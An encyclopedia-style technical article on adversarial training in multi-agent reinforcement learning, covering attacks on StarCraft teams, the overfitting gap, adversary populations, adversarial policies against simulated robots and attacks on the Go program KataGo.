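# Overfitting of adversarial training to fixed perturbations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

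## Multi-agent learning, attacks and adversarial training

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Its proposed uses include traffic lights, driverless cars and mobile-phone networks. A small, well-aimed error in what one agent observes can make a whole team trained this way fail. A common countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the team practises against an *adversary*, a procedure or second learned policy that deliberately interferes with it. The agent or team that must do the task despite the interference is the *protagonist*. Adversarial training often helps, but a protagonist can overfit to its adversary, which means it copes with the attack it practised against but stays weak against others.

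### From one agent to a team

At each time step a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the *value* of a state in the standard way, as the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return.

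A cooperative team is usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). No agent sees the full state of the environment. Each agent gets its own partial observation and chooses an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The agents' combined actions determine the next state, with some randomness, and produce one reward that the whole team shares. Partial observation and the shared reward both help an attacker, because an agent with a partial view has little to check a false observation against, and one agent's mistake lowers the reward for every agent.

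Learning in such a setting is easier if the agents can pool information, which they can do in a simulator. This is the reason for *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history during training, but each agent's policy must run on that agent's history alone. Two learners of this type appear in most of the experiments on robust teams. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *QMIX*, learns a Q-value for each agent and combines them through a mixing network in which raising one agent's value can never lower the team's, so each agent can choose the action with its own highest Q-value. MAPPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, trains the agents' policies directly with the standard algorithm PPO and uses a centralised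 value function only during training.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Much of the testing uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of 14 small battles built from the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. In the scenario 2s3z, two Stalkers and three Zealots (two types of unit) fight an identical army. In corridor, six Zealots must hold a narrow pass against 24 Zerglings.

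An agent observes the distance, position, health, shield and type of each unit within a radius of nine, and the last action of each ally in that range. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy within a radius of six. The team earns reward for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. The main metric is the win rate, and a game that runs out of time counts as a loss.

Without attacks, win rates are high on most maps. Yu and colleagues report median win rates on 2s3z of 100% for MAPPO and 95.3% for QMIX. The learners differ more on harder maps. On 6h_vs_8z, where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, MAPPO wins 88.3% of games and QMIX wins 9.4%. A win rate under attack therefore means little without the *clean performance*, which is the same learner's result on the same map when nothing is perturbed.

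SMAC battles begin in much the same way every time, a weakness that matters more for robustness research than for ordinary benchmarking. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number. On 2s3z and three other maps, teams trained this way with MAPPO did as well as teams with normal observations. False observations cannot hurt a team that does not use its observations. So if a team trained for robustness keeps winning on 2s3z when its observations are corrupted, the win rate alone does not show whether it learned to cope with the corruption or learned a routine that ignores observations.

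### What an adversary can change

A *perturbation* is one change that the adversary makes at one time step. Most of the literature concerns perturbed observations. In an early demonstration on SMAC, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a QMIX team by corrupting one agent's observations. They first used reinforcement learning to find which action by that agent would hurt the team most in the long run, then searched for a small change to the agent's observation that would make it choose that action. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

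The first of those steps made the attack more effective, because an agent has to err at a moment and in a direction that affects the outcome. A simpler attack, which applied a standard method from image classification, left the team at 28.7%, and Lin and colleagues report 3.4% for an agent acting at random. They call these figures rewards, but as percentages they appear to be win rates.

That random baseline is a crude attack on *actions*, since the agent observes correctly but something else overrides its choice. Attacks on observations are closely related to attacks on actions because, as *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) points out, a false observation does harm only by changing what the agent does. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that perturbing one agent's observations was almost as harmful as controlling its actions.

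An adversary can also take over a teammate for the entire game. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned one SMAC unit into a traitor. They froze the other agents' policies and trained the traitor on a reward that went up when allies took damage and down when enemies did. The traitor could not see the other agents' observations or the global state.

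*Messages* are the remaining target. Plain SMAC has no direct example of such an attack because its units have no explicit communication channel. The nearest equivalent to a message is the record of allies' last actions in each observation. An adversary that changed this record to make a teammate seem to be retreating would be doing something close to corrupting a message. To study attacks on messages themselves, researchers have to add a communication channel between agents.

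Adversaries also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, the adversary has the protagonist's network parameters and can compute which change to an input will move the output most. A *black-box* adversary can only watch the protagonist or interact with it. Lin and colleagues needed black-box access to find the harmful action and white-box access to induce it. Keeping the parameters secret offers limited protection. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the agents' observations and does nearly as much damage as white-box attacks in two StarCraft environments.

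The *budget* limits how much the adversary may change. For observations, it is usually a maximum distance between the true observation $o$ and the corrupted one $\hat{o}$, written $\lVert \hat{o} - o \rVert \le \epsilon$. The choice of distance matters. Guo and colleagues let every feature move by at most 0.05, on a scale where SMAC divides each feature by its maximum. Lin and colleagues instead report the sum of all the changes, which is 8.3 on average for an observation with 96 features. A cap of 0.05 per feature would allow a sum of at most 4.8 on an observation of that size, and Lin's attack could concentrate its larger total on a few features. Both perturbations count as "small", but withstanding one does not show that a team can withstand the other. For other targets the budget takes other forms, such as the number of agents the adversary controls.

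Guo and colleagues tested QMIX and MAPPO on two maps, one of them an 11-against-11 battle they created by making the sides equal in an existing scenario. None of these teams had adversarial training.

| Map | Learner | Win rate, no attack | Observations perturbed | One agent a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0.00% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100.00% | 65.62% | 0.00% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100.00% | 0.00% | 6.25% |
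| 11m | MAPPO | 100.00% | 31.25% | 0.00% |

Each cell is based on 32 games, so 9.38% is three wins and 6.25% is two. The gap between QMIX and MAPPO under perturbed observations is too large to be due to chance in those games, although two maps are weak evidence for ranking the learners. The paper states that both learners drop below 15%, which is inconsistent with its numbers for MAPPO. The traitor results also need some discounting, because a five-unit army that loses one member to the other side is already outnumbered. Some of the collapse on 2s3z would presumably have happened even if the traitor had stood still.

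### Training against the adversary

Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective. Write π for the protagonist's policy, or the joint policy of a team, and ν for an adversary from the set $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon$ of all adversaries that respect the budget ε. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}_\epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the return. The inner minimum gives a policy's expected return against the most damaging adversary allowed, which is called its *worst-case performance*. The outer maximum finds the policy with the highest worst-case performance. This form suits a team with one shared reward. When each agent has its own reward, there is no single quantity to maximise and minimise, and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023)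 instead uses an equilibrium between all the agents and their adversaries.

Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for networks of realistic size. What makes the problem approachable is that it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning once one side stands still. If the protagonist's policy does not change, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn to minimise its return. If the adversary does not change, the protagonist faces an environment with peculiar sensors and can learn to act in it. The standard algorithm therefore alternates. For a SMAC team whose observations are under attack, one round goes like this:

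1. The algorithm freezes the adversary's parameters. The team plays a batch of games, and at every time step the adversary reads the true observations and proposes a perturbation, which the algorithm trims to fit the budget. The agents act on the corrupted observations.
2. The algorithm updates the team's parameters to raise its return in those games. It may repeat these first two steps several times. The adversary stays as it was.
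3. Now the algorithm freezes the team and plays another batch. The adversary's reward at each time step is the team's reward with the sign reversed.
4. The algorithm updates the adversary's parameters, again perhaps several times, while the team stays as it was. The next round starts with the stronger adversary.

Step 2 adapts the protagonist to the current adversary, and step 4 adapts the adversary to the current protagonist. Neither step reaches the minimum or the maximum in the formula, but the hope is that many rounds will come close to both.

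The adversary's budget determines how hard the game is. If the budget is zero, the procedure reduces to ordinary training. If it is too large, the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task, so the protagonist has nothing to learn from.

### Where the method came from

Three older methods supply most of the vocabulary and are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed training a protagonist and an adversary in turn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). In their simulated robot tasks, the protagonist learned to walk while the adversary learned to push at its feet. They made the adversary a learner because a protagonist could overfit to one that never changed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to several agents in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic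 Policy Gradient*. Their method, M3DDPG, has no separate adversary. Each agent learns as if all the others were about to act in the way most harmful to it. The algorithm estimates that worst case by shifting the others' actions one small gradient step in the direction that lowers the agent's Q-value. A tiny step gives little robustness, but a large one can stop the agents from learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. It also trains the agent and adversary in turn, but the adversary perturbs a single agent's observations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary PPO agent scored 7117 without an attack and −660 under the strongest attack that the researchers found. Their best ATLA agent, which also had a memory and a penalty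 on abrupt changes of behaviour, scored 6157 and 4806 respectively. An agent trained against an older, weaker attack scored only 447 under the strongest one.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) still uses the alternating training loop to train a flight controller, freezing each side in turn much as Pinto and colleagues did. However, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews evidence that RARL can be unstable and struggle to converge even on simple linear control problems. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the adversary can converge faster than the protagonist and then produce disturbances too aggressive for training to stay stable.

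## What it means to overfit to an adversary

Even when alternating training stays stable, it only shows how well the protagonist copes with the adversary it trained against. Other adversaries with the same powers may do far more damage. The *overfitting gap* is the difference between the protagonist's performance against its training adversary and its performance against these others.

### The overfitting gap

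Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the expected return of protagonist π when adversary ν attacks it, and let $\nu_0$ be the training adversary. The gap is

$$G(\pi,\nu_0) = J(\pi,\nu_0) - \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}_\epsilon} J(\pi,\nu)$$

The subtracted term is the protagonist's worst-case performance. Every adversary in $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon$ perturbs the same thing within the same budget. The training adversary is one of them, so the gap is never negative. Suppose a SMAC team wins 90% of its games against its training adversary but only 20% against the most damaging adversary with the same budget. Its gap in win rate is 70 percentage points.

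A team can have a small gap without being robust. A team that loses every game, attacked or not, has a gap of zero, so anyone who reports a gap also needs to report the worst-case performance.

Since the exact minimum is out of reach, a tester has to go looking for damaging adversaries. Any held-out adversary $\nu'$ leaves the protagonist with at least the minimum return, which means that

$$J(\pi,\nu_0) - J(\pi,\nu') \le G(\pi,\nu_0)$$

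Apart from sampling error, a test gives a lower bound on the gap. One damaging adversary is enough to prove that the gap is at least a certain size, but even a hundred harmless ones are weak evidence that it is small, especially if nobody optimised them against this protagonist. For example, in one of the simulated-robot games in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, while an opponent trained against the same policy won 86%.

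### Fixed and deterministic adversaries

An adversary is *fixed* if its rule does not change while the protagonist trains. It is *deterministic* if it always answers the same situation with the same perturbation. An adversary can have either property without the other. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, use the example of a robot that is learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. The example extends to all four combinations:

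| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Each spot on the path has its own wind direction, which stays the same throughout training. | A coin toss at every step picks the direction, and the odds stay the same throughout training. |
| **Retrained** | Each spot has one wind direction at a time, but the adversary may reverse it after each round of training. | A coin toss picks the direction, and the adversary adjusts the odds at each spot after each round. |

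A robot that trains in a fixed, deterministic wind can learn to lean the right way at each location, and may fall over when the wind drops. Researchers also use attacks that are fixed but stochastic, such as sensor noise with a constant spread. An attack that follows the gradient of the protagonist's current network is deterministic but not fixed, because the perturbation it produces in a given situation changes whenever the network does.

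Schott and colleagues describe the simplest way to train against a fixed adversary. The protagonist first trains without any attack until it stops improving. The adversary then trains against that finished protagonist. Finally, the algorithm freezes the adversary and trains the protagonist again under attack. If the attack uses gradients instead of a learned policy, the algorithm keeps computing them from the protagonist as it was after the first stage, not from the current one.

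Training against a frozen adversary is stable because the adversary cannot pull training far from the environment's normal conditions. Schott and colleagues see two main drawbacks. First, the protagonist can learn to exploit the peculiarities of that one adversary, which they compare to reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designer did not intend). Second, as the protagonist changes its behaviour, it reaches states that a learned adversary never encountered in training, where the adversary may act unexpectedly.

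Retraining the adversary reduces these problems but does not remove them, because the adversary is still fixed while the protagonist updates in the alternating loop. Schott and colleagues warn that a protagonist that trains for too long against one fixed adversary can overfit to it and forget how to handle earlier ones, so that the two sides cycle without making progress. They recommend giving the adversary more updates per round than the protagonist.

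### Failures that look similar

A protagonist can also overfit to its environment, as the SMAC teams that won without seeing the battle had done. A tester can tell the two failures apart by changing only the starting positions or only the adversary. Overfitting to the environment can hide overfitting to an adversary. Those SMAC teams have no gap under observation attacks, but they would probably lose if the battles started differently.

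A weak training adversary is harder to rule out. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return under attack may simply mean that the adversary was weak. By the formula above, a weak training adversary can produce the same large gap as a protagonist that has learned one narrow counter. Running the training adversary against a protagonist that was not trained against it can separate the two cases. If the adversary does serious damage there but little to its own training partner, the partner has learned a specific counter. If it does little damage to either, it was weak, and the obvious remedy is to train it for longer or give it a larger budget. The distinction is less clear for frozen adversaries, which start out strong against the original protagonist and can become weak simply because the protagonist has changed.

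The last possibility is that the protagonist's network is too small to represent a defence against every allowed attack. If so, the protagonist would learn to handle a new attack only by losing its defence against an old one. Researchers can test this by adding the attack that beat the protagonist to its training and checking whether the same network can counter both the new attack and the old ones. A larger network would not necessarily help. Schott and colleagues cite work in which larger networks were sometimes less robust and shrinking the deeper layers helped.

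### Three ways to test a protagonist

The easiest test is to swap adversaries between training runs. Researchers train several pairs of protagonist and adversary, changing only the random seed, and then play every protagonist against every adversary. In the resulting grid of scores, the diagonal pairs each protagonist with the adversary it trained against, and every other cell pairs it with an unfamiliar one. If the diagonal scores are much higher than the rest, the protagonists have overfitted. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that agents which learn independently in a shared environment can overfit to one another's policies. They introduced joint-policy correlation to measure this closely related effect.

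Given their finding, a swap test on a team should keep each team together and exchange only the adversary. If teammates from different runs are mixed, the team may fail because its members cannot coordinate, regardless of the attack. The test can also miss a weakness that only the tested protagonist has, because the borrowed adversaries trained against other protagonists. And if every run happens to produce the same attack, scores will be similar across the grid even if the protagonists have overfit to that attack.

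Training a new adversary against the finished protagonist avoids both problems. With the protagonist frozen, this training searches directly for the minimum in the formula, so it will usually give a tighter bound than a swap. It requires another training run, and the result depends on the new adversary's initialization and how long it trains.

A third test changes the kind of attack, for instance by overriding the actions of a team trained with corrupted observations. Failure on this test does not prove a gap in the sense defined above, because the new adversary has powers the training adversary lacked.

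### Swapping adversaries: the RAP experiments

Vinitsky and colleagues ran a swap test to support their method, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations). Their work is single-agent, with one learner controlling one simulated robot. The robots are the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The adversary sees what the robot sees and adds its own action to the robot's, limited to a quarter of the robot's action range.

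RAP starts with several adversary networks with different random weights. Before each episode, the algorithm picks one uniformly at random to attack for the whole episode. PPO then updates the robot's policy on all the episodes and each adversary only on the episodes it took part in. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on the random starting weights and gradient noise to keep them different. With only one adversary, the method is ordinary adversarial training.

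One experiment compared agents trained with one adversary to agents trained with three. A heat map shows how agents from each seed performed against adversaries from each seed. Each cell covers 20 trials and, in the three-adversary case, averages over all three adversaries from the same seed. The single-adversary agents scored well against the adversary from their own seed, but their performance against an adversary from any other seed was "extremely sub-par". The three-adversary agents held up against adversaries from every seed.

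The single-adversary result is convincing evidence of overfitting. The adversaries did little harm to the agents they trained with but serious damage to agents from other seeds, so they cannot have been weak. The three-adversary result is harder to interpret, because high scores across the whole grid could result from robust agents or from weak adversaries.

Vinitsky and colleagues recognised this and checked it with a test that had no adversary, changing the robots' mass and friction instead. The validation set, which they also used to choose training settings, varied both across a range. The held-out set had eight combinations per robot, each with high friction on some surfaces and body parts and low friction on others. The scores below are average rewards over ten seeds.

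| Robot | Test set | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper | Held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-Cheetah | Validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| Half-Cheetah | Held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant | Validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
| Ant | Held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

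The Hopper results support their case well. Training with three adversaries raised the held-out score by 75% over training with one, and on the validation set one adversary was slightly worse than none. But the gain came mostly from five of the eight held-out combinations. On the other three, all the adversarially trained agents scored between about 490 and 610. Scores improved modestly on Half-Cheetah and hardly at all on Ant. When Hopper was tested with populations of up to eleven adversaries, held-out scores rose until there were three and then generally declined.

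The check is also indirect. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries cannot imitate large changes in mass and friction. The three-adversary agents' better scores on altered robots show that they learned something useful, but their adversaries may still have been weak. A more direct test would let those adversaries attack the single-adversary agents, or train new adversaries against the three-adversary agents.

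### A new attack on a defended robot

Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against policies that had already been trained. Their main example is a game between two simulated humanoids, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. There are no teams. The adversary controls only the blocker's body, so it can affect the runner by getting in its way or by changing what the runner sees.

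The runner was already a strong player, having trained against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It won by lying in positions that confused the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

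As a defence, they then trained the runner further against this one blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10% (the paper gives both 86% and 87% for the original rate). But when they repeated the attack and trained new blockers against the defended runner, the new blockers won at least as often as the first one had originally. The runner won about 90% of its games against the blocker it had trained with and no more than about 13% against a new one, an overfitting gap of at least about 75 percentage points. The first blocker was not a weak opponent, since it had won about 87% of its games before the runner's extra training.

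The defended runner could also no longer play well against a normal blocker. A second version, trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker at random in each episode, largely avoided this problem. It lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, up from 48% before the defensive training. New adversaries beat this version as thoroughly as the first.

The extra training did force new blockers to win in a different way. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner instead of confusing it from a distance. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that repeated rounds of attack and defence might protect against a wider range of adversaries.

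### Repeated defence in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated defence on KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Go is a two-player game, so the adversary is the opponent, and it can only make legal moves. Earlier researchers had found an opponent that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, although it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

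KataGo's developer had responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on this attack. The December 2023 version no longer lost to the original attacker, but it did lose to new ones. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that used a variant of the ring and won 65% of games. Another used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% when KataGo searched less deeply. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and in the same conditions the two attackers won 3% and 0% of games against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75%.

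They also ran a more systematic defence of their own, with nine rounds that alternated between the two sides:

1. The defender trained on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% against itself, to preserve its general skill.
2. Once its win rate levelled off, the algorithm froze the defender and trained the attacker against it, starting from the previous attacker.

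The defender trained against an attacker that changed every round, rather than a fixed one. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games against the attackers it had trained with. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against three attackers it had not trained against. One was the next attacker in the sequence. The other two started from older attackers and had no access to the intermediate defenders. They were named atari, for leaving stones open to capture, and stall, for passing early in the game. In the table below, search is the number of look-ahead steps the defender takes before each move.

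| New attacker | Defender's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next in sequence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Next in sequence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

With 300 search steps, the defender won about 97% of its games against the current attacker during its last round of training. It won only 9% against the stall attacker, even with 512 steps, which should have made it stronger. Its overfitting gap at 512 steps is therefore roughly 88 points or more. The nine rounds of training did give some protection. Neither the atari nor the stall attacker had much success against deep search, whereas the original ring attack had worked on the undefended program even when it searched deeply.

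A lack of network capacity does not explain these results very well. The same network could defend against all the earlier attackers at once, and each new defence took little compute to learn. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacks took 5,114. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and a ring attacker adapted to it won 78% of games.

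The experiments also show how easily a tester can underestimate the gap. In rounds five, six and eight, the newly trained attackers did poorly, so the defenders from those rounds looked robust. The attacker trained after round nine beat all of those defenders, even with 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck refining mediocre strategies. The original ring attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Stopping that run earlier would have made KataGo look much safer than it was.

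All the attackers from the nine rounds used some version of the ring, varying its size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a human who knew how to beat one version could almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn each variation separately.

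## Why training against one deterministic adversary leaves policies brittle

A four-step argument explains how a team of learning agents, like the Go defender, can end up learning to counter one attack at a time:

1. If a team's policy does not change, some deterministic attack does as much damage as any attack can.
2. Training against that attack rewards the team only for countering it.
3. The best counter to one attack can be the worst reply to another.
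4. Retraining the team and the adversary in turn may therefore go round in circles, or stop at a point where neither side can improve by a small change.

Each step holds only under certain conditions, so the argument shows that overfitting can happen, not that it always will.

### The most damaging attack can be deterministic

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) analyses a single agent whose observations are under attack. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and shows the agent a state $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\hat{s}$, but the environment transitions from $s$.

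With the agent's policy π frozen, the adversary's task is ordinary reinforcement learning, as in the alternating loop, and its action is the choice of $\hat{s}$. Under the most damaging attack, the value $V(s)$ of each state to the agent satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ and $R$ is the reward. The sums give the agent's expected return if it sees $\hat{s}$ now and the adversary attacks optimally from then on. The adversary picks the $\hat{s}$ that makes this return lowest. It gains nothing by choosing at random among several false states, because the expected return would then be an average of their returns, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

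*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends this to teams by treating the agents' adversaries as one decision-maker that picks every agent's observation. Both results assume that the adversary sees the full state and that each agent reacts only to its current observation. If the agents remember earlier observations, as many SMAC agents do, the adversary would have to know those too. An adversary with a partial view, such as the traitor in Guo and colleagues' experiments, may need memory or randomness to do the most damage.

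### The team learns to read a fixed attack

Han and colleagues prove that a team facing a fixed adversary is in an ordinary Dec-POMDP with an altered observation function. Training increases the team's return under that observation function, but the objective doesn't depend on how the team would perform under a different one.

Some deterministic attacks are particularly easy to counter. If an attack replaces each true state with its own distinct false state, it only relabels the states, and the agents lose no information. Han and colleagues prove that a fixed attack of this type leaves the team with a game equivalent to the one without an attack. For example, if an adversary always shows an enemy on the left when it is on the right, and the reverse, the team can learn to go to the side opposite the one shown and play as well as it would without an attack. A team that has learned this will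 go the wrong way when the attack stops.

If the adversary instead tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to swap the sides, the observation carries no information about which side the enemy is on, so the team has to learn to play without relying on it. A deterministic attack that showed every enemy on the left would have the same effect. A fixed attack is poor for training when the team can decode it, as it can with many deterministic attacks.

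### A good counter to one attack can fail against another

Han and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a two-state game in which two agents each choose between two actions. The team earns one point per time step if the agents choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second. The team switches states when the actions match and stays in the same state when they differ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a team that earns a point at every step has a return of 100.

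Suppose the agents choose the same action when they see the first state and different actions when they see the second. They earn the maximum return of 100 without an attack, but the minimum of 0 if the adversary always swaps the two states in both agents' observations. The opposite policy earns 100 against the swap and 0 without it.

The following invented game has two attacks, A and B, and a team that can learn one of four policies. Real conflicts are probably less extreme than the one in this game. The figures are win rates.

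| Policy | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Counter-A | 70% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Counter-B | 70% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Cautious | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A team that trains only on attack A will learn counter-A, the policy with the highest win rate against that attack. Counter-A wins more often under attack A than without an attack, because it relies on the attack being present. Its overfitting gap is 80 percentage points, and its worst-case win rate is lower than that of the ordinary policy, which had no adversarial training. The cautious policy is the most robust, but training on attack A alone will not select it because its win rate against that attack is 30 percentage points lower than counter-A's.

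After Gleave and colleagues trained their simulated runner against one adversarial blocker, the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites this result as evidence that retraining on one strong attack can make a policy weaker against others.

The conflict disappears if the permitted perturbations hardly affect what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst attack reduces the agent's return by at most a constant times the largest change a perturbation can cause in its action probabilities. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that constant is about 19,800, while the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

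### Cycles and dead ends

Retraining the adversary doesn't necessarily lead the team to the cautious policy. Suppose the adversary in the invented game starts with attack A, and each side in turn trains until it finds its best reply to the other. The team learns counter-A and wins 90% of its games. The adversary then switches to B, and the team's win rate drops to 10%. The team learns counter-B and wins 90% again, until the adversary returns to A. The team never learns the cautious policy, because one of the two counters always does better against the current attack. The training curve would show the team recovering in every round.

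Liu and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to demonstrate the problem. They tested four training methods in which both players learn at the same speed. The players either took small gradient steps or jumped straight to their best replies, and they updated their policies either simultaneously or in turn. None of these methods came close to the policy that an opponent cannot exploit, which is to play each move a third of the time. Players who jump to best replies cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back.

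Gradient training can also get stuck without cycling. Suppose the team in the invented game has learned counter-A, and every small change to the adversary's network weakens its attack. Attack B would cut the team's win rate to 10%, but producing it would require a large change to the adversary's network. Both sides stop improving, and the team appears to hold a steady 90% win rate against an adversary that is still training. Tseng and colleagues suspected something like this when several of their Go attackers stalled. No general method reliably avoids such problems. Liu and colleagues cite a result showing that even finding a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve by a small change, is computationally hard for the broad class of problems that includes these games.

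### Why random attacks can still help in training

If a deterministic attack is always among the most damaging, an adversary has no reason to randomise against a finished policy. During training, however, the choice of attacks also affects which policy the team learns.

Suppose the adversary in the invented game uses attack A in half of the games and attack B in the other half. The ordinary policy wins 30% overall, each counter-policy wins 50%, and the cautious policy wins 60%, so the team learns the cautious policy. None of the four policies, and no random choice among them, can guarantee a win rate above 60%, because none wins more than 60% against this even mix. Against the cautious policy, attack A alone does as much damage as the mix, but training on A alone would have produced counter-A.

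A team can also overfit to a stochastic adversary if the odds are too lopsided. Cautious is the best reply when the adversary uses A in 37.5% to 62.5% of games. If it uses A in 80% of games, counter-A wins 74% overall, so the team learns counter-A instead, and its worst-case win rate is the same 10% as before.

The example leaves out memory. If the adversary uses one attack for a whole game, a team with memory might work out which attack it faces and switch to the right counter. That could be better than playing cautiously throughout, but only against attacks the team recognises.

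If the adversary sees the full state, at least one deterministic attack on a team with frozen policies is as damaging as any randomized one, so a tester looking for the worst attack needs to search only deterministic ones.

### When deterministic policies are enough

The team may also need randomness. An ordinary task with a fully visible state always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it may not have one when an adversary corrupts the observations. When the adversary attacks actions, whether randomness is necessary depends on how it interferes. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares two single-agent cases.

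In the first case, the adversary takes over with probability α and performs its own action $\bar{a}$ in place of the agent's action $a$. If $Q$ is the value of an action, the expected result is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,Q(s,\bar{a})$$

The two actions contribute separately, so neither side gains by guessing what the other is about to do. Tessler and colleagues prove that deterministic policies are enough for both sides in this setting, and that a form of alternating training converges. In each round, the agent finds its best policy against the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction η of the way towards the most damaging action in each state, judged by the current values. Each round multiplies the distance from the correct value by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. Training therefore converges to the solution instead of cycling, even when η is 1 and the adversary switches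 completely to the most damaging action. The proof assumes exact calculations for every state, which are not possible with large neural networks.

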